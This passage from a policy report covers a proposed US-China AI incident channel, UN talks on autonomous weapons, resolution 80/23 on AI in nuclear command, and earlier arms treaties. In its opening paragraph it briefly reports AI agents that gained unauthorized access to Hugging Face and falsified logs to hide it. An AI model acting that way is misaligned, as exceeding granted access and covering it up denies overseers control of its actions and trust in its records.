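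The governments would then have to agree on a threshold. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent that gains unauthorized access to computers in either country. Recent cases include the agents that entered Hugging Face and tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents and unexpected behaviour in AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She says news of an incident affecting nuclear command should reach both leaders quickly.

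None of these triggers clearly covers the chatbot error that nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship. The chatbot did not break into anything, nobody attacked, no damage occurred, and the mistake arose in routine intelligence work rather than research. A channel for dangerous military errors would need a threshold based on what nearly happened. Company reporting would not be enough, because the armed forces would have to report their own mistakes, and they have far more reason to keep quiet than a company legally required to report.

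A government could also abuse the channel by describing a deliberate attack as an accident. The timing of a warning would help the other side judge whether to believe it. A warning sent before the victim has noticed anything is more credible than an explanation given after the victim has traced the attack, because the government sending it gives up the chance to deny responsibility.

Few of these arrangements are public. Two days after the summit, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that nobody had said which incidents would qualify or what the two sides would tell each other. Bessent gave a speech about the channel on 10 November, but a week later *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) found that there was still no public information on who would staff it or what would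 happen after an alert.

| What the channel needs | Public position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Reporting by companies | Partial rules in both countries; no announced link to the channel |
| Reporting by armed forces | Nothing announced |
| A threshold | Nothing announced |
| Named contacts and technical staff | Nothing announced; Triolo suggests existing AI safety institutes or new regulators |
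| A procedure after an alert | Nothing announced |
| Protection of secrets | Nothing announced |
| A working line | Agreed in September; no announcement that it has opened |

The governments may have settled some of this in private. But without agencies that can test models, set thresholds and follow up, a leaders' endorsement produces "a channel rather than a process", as Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* puts it.

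### Shenzhen and the missing November round

The September texts promised another round of the dialogue in November. In his speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). By early December, neither government had announced that a separate round had taken place. The Korea Times had taken the promised round to be the leaders' meeting at the Asia-Pacific summit. If that was the intention, the round took place in Shenzhen on 19 November, but without the exchange among specialists that Bessent had described.

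Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen. The table compares what each side said about it, using Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) for Xi, KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) for Trump, and AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) for Bessent.

| Speaker | Where | What he said | Mentions military use |
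|---|---|---|---|
| Xi | Meeting with Trump on 19 November, as reported by Xinhua | The two countries should prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control" | No |
| Trump | White House briefing, 20 November | He and Xi would create "joint guardrails" | No |
| Bessent | CNBC interview, 20 November | AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" | Yes |

The three statements don't contradict one another, but Xi's could describe almost any AI policy, and Trump gave no details or dates. The only source for the military understanding is Bessent, who heads the Treasury rather than the Pentagon, and no written statement from the talks included it.

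He also described it in three different ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, which would include choosing a target or raising an alert level. He then spoke of "major military actions", and later of not launching a "major military operation" without a human. The first version would go well beyond the 2024 statement, because it would cover conventional war and the steps before a nuclear decision, though it would still require only that a person be involved. The last version might not cover a warning program, since raising an alarm is not an operation.

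Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear rules about which decisions belong to people, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. He also said there are still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war. Writing them would be a useful task for the dialogue, and officials could do it without revealing how any real system works.

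In June, Trump ordered a rewrite of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, and the new version will be one way to check Bessent's account. If the understanding is real, the new directive should at least require a person to approve major attacks. Outsiders have no comparable Chinese document to check.

### Results so far

Talks matter if they change what armed forces do, if officials use the arrangements they create, or if those arrangements still work in a crisis. There is no public sign that an American-Chinese understanding has changed how either military builds, tests or uses AI. The incident channel does not yet meet the second condition, since neither government has reported using it or even opening it.

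The dialogue has not really faced the third test. It has survived some commercial disputes. In the spring of 2026 the White House accused Chinese entities of stealing technology on an "industrial scale" and Beijing blocked an acquisition by Meta, but the leaders still agreed to start talks. The Shenzhen meeting went ahead three days after the United States tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips. A military crisis would be much harder for the dialogue to survive. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

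Former negotiators do not expect quick progress. McGuire, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, said the limited results of the September summit may be about as much as the relationship allows. In his view, the United States is ahead in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so neither wants to slow down. He still thinks talks could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence.

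Vaddi worries that the 2024 statement will be hard to turn into a commitment that each side could rely on, because each government would need to understand how AI is entering the other's forces, and both keep that secret. He also doubts that the United States would give up AI that helps it find enemy submarines, even though it wants its own submarines to stay hidden. These obstacles suggest that the next agreement will be about reporting accidents, which would not require either country to give up a weapon.

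Ten weeks after the September summit, the public still did not know who would answer a call on the AI channel. The 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow opened ten weeks after the two governments signed a memorandum specifying its cables, equipment and routes. The best argument for patience is that early hotlines were modest too. Washington and Moscow did not use theirs in a major crisis for almost four years, and Sisson thinks that even a modest agreement could become a foundation for more. A published threshold, a named office on each side or a successful test message would show that the AI channel is developing as the hotline did.

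### What a two-country track leaves out

Russia is the most important country missing from the talks. McGuire says it is the only country with an automated system for nuclear decisions, referring to Perimeter. He attributes this to Russian doubts that officers would carry out a launch order and to fear of an attack that kills the leadership. American officials have more confidence in their own chain of command, so they see little benefit in automating it. If he is right, Russia has the strongest motive of any nuclear power to automate.

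Trump and Xi met Vladimir Putin together in Shenzhen on the same day, which gave them a chance to raise the subject with him. The three leaders declared that nuclear war cannot be won and agreed to pursue a dialogue on nuclear risks, according to EconoTimes' *Trump, Putin and Xi Commit to Nuclear-Risk Dialogue in Shenzhen* (2026). The subjects that Head Topics' *Xi, Trump and Putin Hold First Trilateral Summit in Shenzhen* lists from the Chinese account and the joint declaration include Ukraine, the Middle East, Korea, energy and reform of the United Nations, but not AI. AI may have come up in private, but no public account reports that it did.

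India and Pakistan, which have the least time to assess an attack, are also outside the American-Chinese talks, as is North Korea. An analyst quoted in UA.News' *US, Chinese and Russian leaders announce lower nuclear risks* noted that the three countries' declaration on nuclear risks left out North Korea too.

Russia's absence also limits what the United States can offer China. American satellites and radars watch for missiles from both countries, and the same officers and software assess the data. If the United States promised China to keep AI out of missile warning, it would also give up that AI against Russia, with no promise from Russia in return. A pledge to leave the final launch decision to humans avoids this problem because the United States already wants to do that. An agreement on AI in warning or advice would probably need Russia's participation, and the new three-way dialogue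 on nuclear risks is the most obvious place to seek it.

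## What UN negotiations on military AI have produced

Russia, India, Pakistan and North Korea are not part of the American-Chinese talks, but all four belong to the United Nations. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in UN forums since 2013, and in 2025 the General Assembly passed its first resolution on AI in nuclear command. Neither effort had produced a binding rule by early December 2026.

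### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

The talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a framework convention from 1980 with 128 parties. Its protocols restrict particular weapons, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The parties held their first informal meeting on autonomous weapons in May 2014 and decided in 2016 to set up a group of governmental experts.

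According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), the laws of war already cover autonomous weapons, but states disagree about whether to add specific bans and restrictions. Some autonomous weapons use no AI. For example, a missile that circles until it detects a radar and then dives on it can work with ordinary programming.

By the CCW's review conference in December 2021, 40 countries had called for new law on autonomous weapons, including Pakistan and China, though China wanted to restrict only their use. Most parties wanted to open negotiations, but Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) mainly blames Russia, the United States, India and Israel for preventing this. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a ban and is not neutral, but each of the four has since voted against at least one UN resolution on the subject. The United States proposed two years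 of work on a voluntary code of conduct, which attracted little support. The parties agreed only to meet for ten days in 2022 to consider "possible measures", if there was enough money.

In 2023 states gave the expert group up to three years to agree on elements of an instrument. The group finished on 5 September 2026. Its report describes what an autonomous weapon is, affirms that complying with the law requires human control and judgement, and includes restrictions on systems that cannot comply.

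Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists what was removed from the report because certain states, including Russia and the United States, objected. The final version does not mention the design and development of weapons, ethics, or whether a system is predictable and explainable. It also covers only the laws of war rather than international law as a whole, so it leaves out the human rights law that governs police forces. The omission of design may matter most. The person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know what it will hit, or when and where, so engineers decide much of an attack long before it happens.

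At the next review conference, in November 2026, seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed to start negotiating rules at once. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of the year. The United States and Russia opposed a binding text, and some delegations rejected even the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

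*Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (CNA, 2026) reports that early on 21 November the parties agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028. Yeni Şafak uses "develop" instead, probably because its source was a Swiss broadcaster. Both words are weaker than "negotiate", because governments can elaborate a voluntary declaration as easily as a treaty. The expert group will write the instrument and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, said the possibility of a binding instrument was "still open", according to Anews. The International Committee of the Red Cross called the result a missed opportunity.

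Even a binding protocol would take years to enter into force. It would take effect six months after 20 states had accepted it, and would bind only states that had accepted it. The CCW's protocol on blinding lasers took 33 months from agreement to entry into force. At that pace, a protocol agreed in November 2028 would take effect in August 2031, 17 years after the first Geneva meeting.

### How 163 votes led to so little

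The CCW's parties decide by consensus, so a single objection blocks a text, but a government that dislikes a text can let it pass by staying silent. The chair therefore softens the wording until nobody objects, and the result is what the most reluctant party will tolerate.

The General Assembly works by majority vote, but its resolutions are only recommendations. In October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons in the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament and is open to every member state. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026) lists the five opponents as the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea.

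All but 30 of the UN's 193 members voted for the resolution. Two of the 128 CCW parties, the Holy See and Palestine, have no vote in the Assembly, so at least 96 parties must have called for negotiations in October. Four of the five states that voted against it are also CCW parties (North Korea is not), and any one of them could block a mandate in November.

However, fewer governments were pressing for a treaty than the 163 that voted for a recommendation. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states that had expressly supported moving to negotiations, 70 of them CCW parties. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* puts the number that wanted binding rules fairly soon at around 100. If the CCW could decide by a two-thirds majority, it would need 86 parties, so the 70 would have fallen short, but the 100 would probably have been enough.

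The General Assembly's resolutions have become more demanding, while support for them has barely changed. The table shows the committee votes. The 2023 figures come from the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. The figures for the next two years come from two pages by Stop Killer Robots, a campaign coalition: *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) and *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025).

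| Year | For | Against | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | A report on states' views |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | Talks in New York that all states could join |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | Completion of the elements "with a view to future negotiations" |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | Negotiations |

The countries voting against the resolutions have changed more than the number of opponents. India voted against the first resolution but did not vote against any in 2025 or 2026. The United States did not oppose the first but voted against the last two. China abstained in 2023 and again in the full Assembly's vote in December 2025.

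### Resolution 80/23, paragraph by paragraph

Mexico, Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta proposed General Assembly resolution 80/23 on AI in nuclear command. Other countries had tested nuclear weapons in what are now Kazakhstan and Kiribati.

In the preamble, the UN General Assembly expresses concern that AI-driven decisions could reduce human control and shorten the time to respond, and that AI systems could malfunction, suffer intrusions or produce "hallucinations", which are false but plausible outputs. It also takes note of the American-Chinese statement of November 2024 and the British and French pledge on human control. The United States, Britain and France voted against the resolution, and China abstained.

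Four operative paragraphs follow:

1. The Assembly "demands" that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, with or without AI. "Demands" is a forceful verb for a text without legal force. The paragraph is wider than the American-Chinese statement because it covers whole systems, including warning, and not only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It does not define control.
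2. The Assembly urges nuclear-weapon states that have not yet done so to publish policies that put human control into practice and rule out systems that "autonomously initiate" decisions on nuclear use. They may inform other governments voluntarily and need not reveal anything that would harm national security. In the NPT, the term "nuclear-weapon states" means only the P5, so India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea could argue that the paragraph does not apply to them.
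3. The Assembly stresses the urgent need for common understandings and confidence-building measures, which states would develop in existing forums.
4. The Assembly puts the subject on the provisional agenda of its next session, which began in September 2026.

The second paragraph comes closest to what a treaty would contain, because it prohibits a specific act by any system and calls for evidence that governments have applied the rule. A government could satisfy most of the remaining text by repeating statements it has already made.

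The committee approved the draft by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, and the full Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the nine opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States. Their stated objections included the text's limited attention to AI's benefits and the lack of agreed definitions.

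The Assembly voted on two related resolutions the same day, which helps to show what each government was objecting to.

| Resolution of 1 December 2025 | For | Against | Abstaining | Nuclear-armed states against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in nuclear command | 118 | 9 | 44 | United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea |
| Autonomous weapons | 164 | 6 | 7 | United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea |
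| Military AI in general | 167 | 5 | 5 | United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea |

Britain and France opposed the nuclear text but neither opposed the other two nor abstained on them, so their objection seems to concern UN scrutiny of their nuclear forces rather than rules on military AI in general. The United States and Russia opposed all three texts.

In 2024, before Donald Trump returned to office, only Russia and North Korea voted against the committee's first resolution on military AI, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*.

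### What followed in 2026

RSIS expected resolution 80/23 to be a platform for continuing dialogue, even though every nuclear-armed state had opposed it or abstained. The Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) more cautiously described a move towards risk reduction that great-power rivalry and uneven national commitments would limit.

So far, the Assembly is only known to have debated the subject again. On 19 October 2026, Manish Tewari, an Indian member of parliament, told the First Committee that AI in nuclear command "raises real questions" and that people should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (News India Times, 2026) reports that he also offered to turn India's promise never to use nuclear weapons first into a multilateral legal arrangement. Press coverage of the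 autumn votes mentions texts on autonomous weapons and nuclear disarmament but no successor to resolution 80/23, so it is unclear whether any government proposed one. In early December, the parties to the nuclear ban treaty separately called for human control, according to *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use* (Lederer, 2026).

The resolution on military AI in general led to an "informal exchange" between states and non-governmental organizations in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, describes it as the first such gathering under UN auspices. The UN's disarmament office was to summarize the exchange for the Assembly, so the result was a record of views.

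AI also came up at the NPT review conference that failed in May 2026, but there is no sign that it caused the failure. Russia opposed a passage on human control, but the parties still could not agree after a later draft dropped it. In October, 150 states backed a Japanese resolution that recorded the failure and called on the nuclear-weapon states to meet their disarmament obligations, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026).

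### Voluntary declarations and summits

Governments that wanted quicker results also drafted voluntary texts outside the United Nations. In February 2023 the Netherlands held the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a short "call to action". The United States also announced its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy there. By late November 2024, 58 countries had endorsed it, but Russia and China had not.

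| Text | Endorsements | Notable absentees |
|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 | Russia |
| American political declaration, announced in February 2023 | 58 by November 2024 | Russia, China |
| REAIM blueprint, Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 | Russia, China |
| REAIM principles, A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of 85 countries attending | Russia, China, United States |

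The voluntary track moved much faster than the Geneva talks, producing these texts in months rather than years. But its support shrank. Britain and France endorsed the 2026 principles, while the countries with the three largest nuclear arsenals did not. Although the principles were not binding, they were more specific than the call to action, which may have put some governments off. Kenya is due to host the next summit in April 2027.

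Making the text voluntary therefore did not keep the strongest military powers involved. The United States stayed out even though its allies could endorse the text in two days, which suggests that the slowness of treaty-making was not the main obstacle.

### Did AI outrun the diplomats?

Brazil's ambassador in Geneva, Frederico Meyer, said in November 2026 that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy". The dates support him.

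| Year | Talks on autonomous weapons | AI and its military use |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | First informal meeting | Software approaches human accuracy at matching photographs of faces |
| 2017 | The expert group first meets | Google researchers publish the transformer, the design behind today's language models |
| 2019 | Eleven non-binding guiding principles | GPT-2 writes passable paragraphs |
| 2021 | No agreement to negotiate | A UN panel reports that drones in Libya may have attacked without a link to an operator |
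| 2023 | Mandate to agree on elements of an instrument | Chatbots spread widely after the release of ChatGPT the previous November |
| 2026 | Two more years, with legal force undecided | Ukraine has used AI-guided drones on a large scale, and the US military uses AI to identify targets in Iran |

But the table does not show that the technology caused the delay. The Pentagon's 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon is almost the same as the one Anews gives in 2026. It describes what a weapon does, so neither the transformer nor ChatGPT made it obsolete, and diplomats could have written a ban around it at the first meeting. They still argued for years about which weapons to include, and China's narrow definition shows that such arguments can protect a weapons programme as well as clarify a text.

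Technical change probably damaged the talks in another way. In 2014, a government that accepted a ban would have given up a weapon it might one day build. By 2026, it might have had to give up the kinds of drones its soldiers were already using or it expected an enemy to use. The slow start therefore made later objections more likely. Meyer's complaint is right about the growing gap, but it does not explain why diplomacy was slow in the first place.

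The meeting schedule explains a little of the delay, since governments held only ten days of talks in 2022. But they chose that schedule and could have met more often if they had all wanted a result.

### Faster treaties, and who stayed outside

Three earlier treaties help distinguish the slowness of international lawmaking from opposition by powerful states. The CCW's parties agreed on the first, a ban on lasers designed to blind people. Supporters frustrated with the CCW organized separate conferences that produced the other two, on anti-personnel land mines and cluster munitions (bombs and shells that scatter many small explosives).

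| Treaty | How states could decide | From start of talks to agreed text | In force | Nuclear-armed states outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers (1995) | Consensus | Under 2 years | 1998 | None of the P5 |
| Land mines (1997) | Two-thirds vote if necessary | 11 months | 1999 | United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel, North Korea |
| Cluster munitions (2008) | Two-thirds vote if necessary | 15 months | 2010 | The same seven |
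| Autonomous weapons | Consensus | No text after 12 years | Not applicable | Not applicable |

The ban on blinding lasers is the most useful comparison because it came from the same forum, under the same consensus rule, and covered a new technology before armies had used it widely. Expert talks began in 1994, while the United States still opposed a ban. The Pentagon changed its policy in September 1995, and the parties adopted the protocol the next month. The major powers gave up little, because the weapon was of limited value and armies could keep lasers for other purposes.

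In 1996, the CCW's parties agreed only to tighten existing restrictions on land mines. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to sign a complete ban by the end of 1997. At the final negotiations, in Oslo in September 1997, the United States asked for exceptions, including one for mines in Korea. The other states refused and finished the treaty without the United States. Under a consensus rule, they would have had to accept the exceptions or end the talks without a treaty.

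The treaty on cluster munitions began in a similar way. After the CCW's parties failed to agree on a negotiating mandate in November 2006, Norway gathered willing states in February 2007, and they adopted a ban in Dublin in May 2008. The United States later backed a weaker protocol inside the CCW. About 50 states opposed it in 2011 because it would have permitted weapons the new treaty banned, and the CCW's parties dropped it. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could do the same in 2028 if the Geneva draft is too weak.

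These cases support the view that opposition from strong military powers causes most of the delay. Diplomats wrote all three texts quickly, either because those powers agreed or because the other governments went ahead without them. But a treaty on autonomy would need harder definitions and might take longer even among willing states. Land mines and cluster munitions had already killed many civilians, and a soldier can recognize either weapon by sight.

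Great-power opposition is not the only reason there is no treaty. Human Rights Watch was already recommending an independent process in 2021, but the governments that want a treaty have kept returning to a forum where a single objection can block them. They seem to value a treaty that includes the United States and Russia more than one they could finish soon. The land mine and cluster munition treaties give them some reason for this. Russia, Ukraine and the United States have not joined the ban on cluster munitions. Russia and Ukraine have used the weapons against each other, and the United States supplied them to Ukraine in 2023. In 2025, Lithuania left the cluster munition treaty, and it and four other European states gave notice that they would leave the land mine treaty.

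An independent treaty on autonomous weapons could still be worthwhile, because many countries can buy or build armed drones. Even without the largest producers, it could stop its members from using autonomous weapons. A treaty on AI in nuclear command would need at least some of the nine nuclear-armed countries to join, because only they have systems to restrict. Britain and France are the only two of the nine that joined the treaties on land mines and cluster munitions, and both voted against resolution 80/23.
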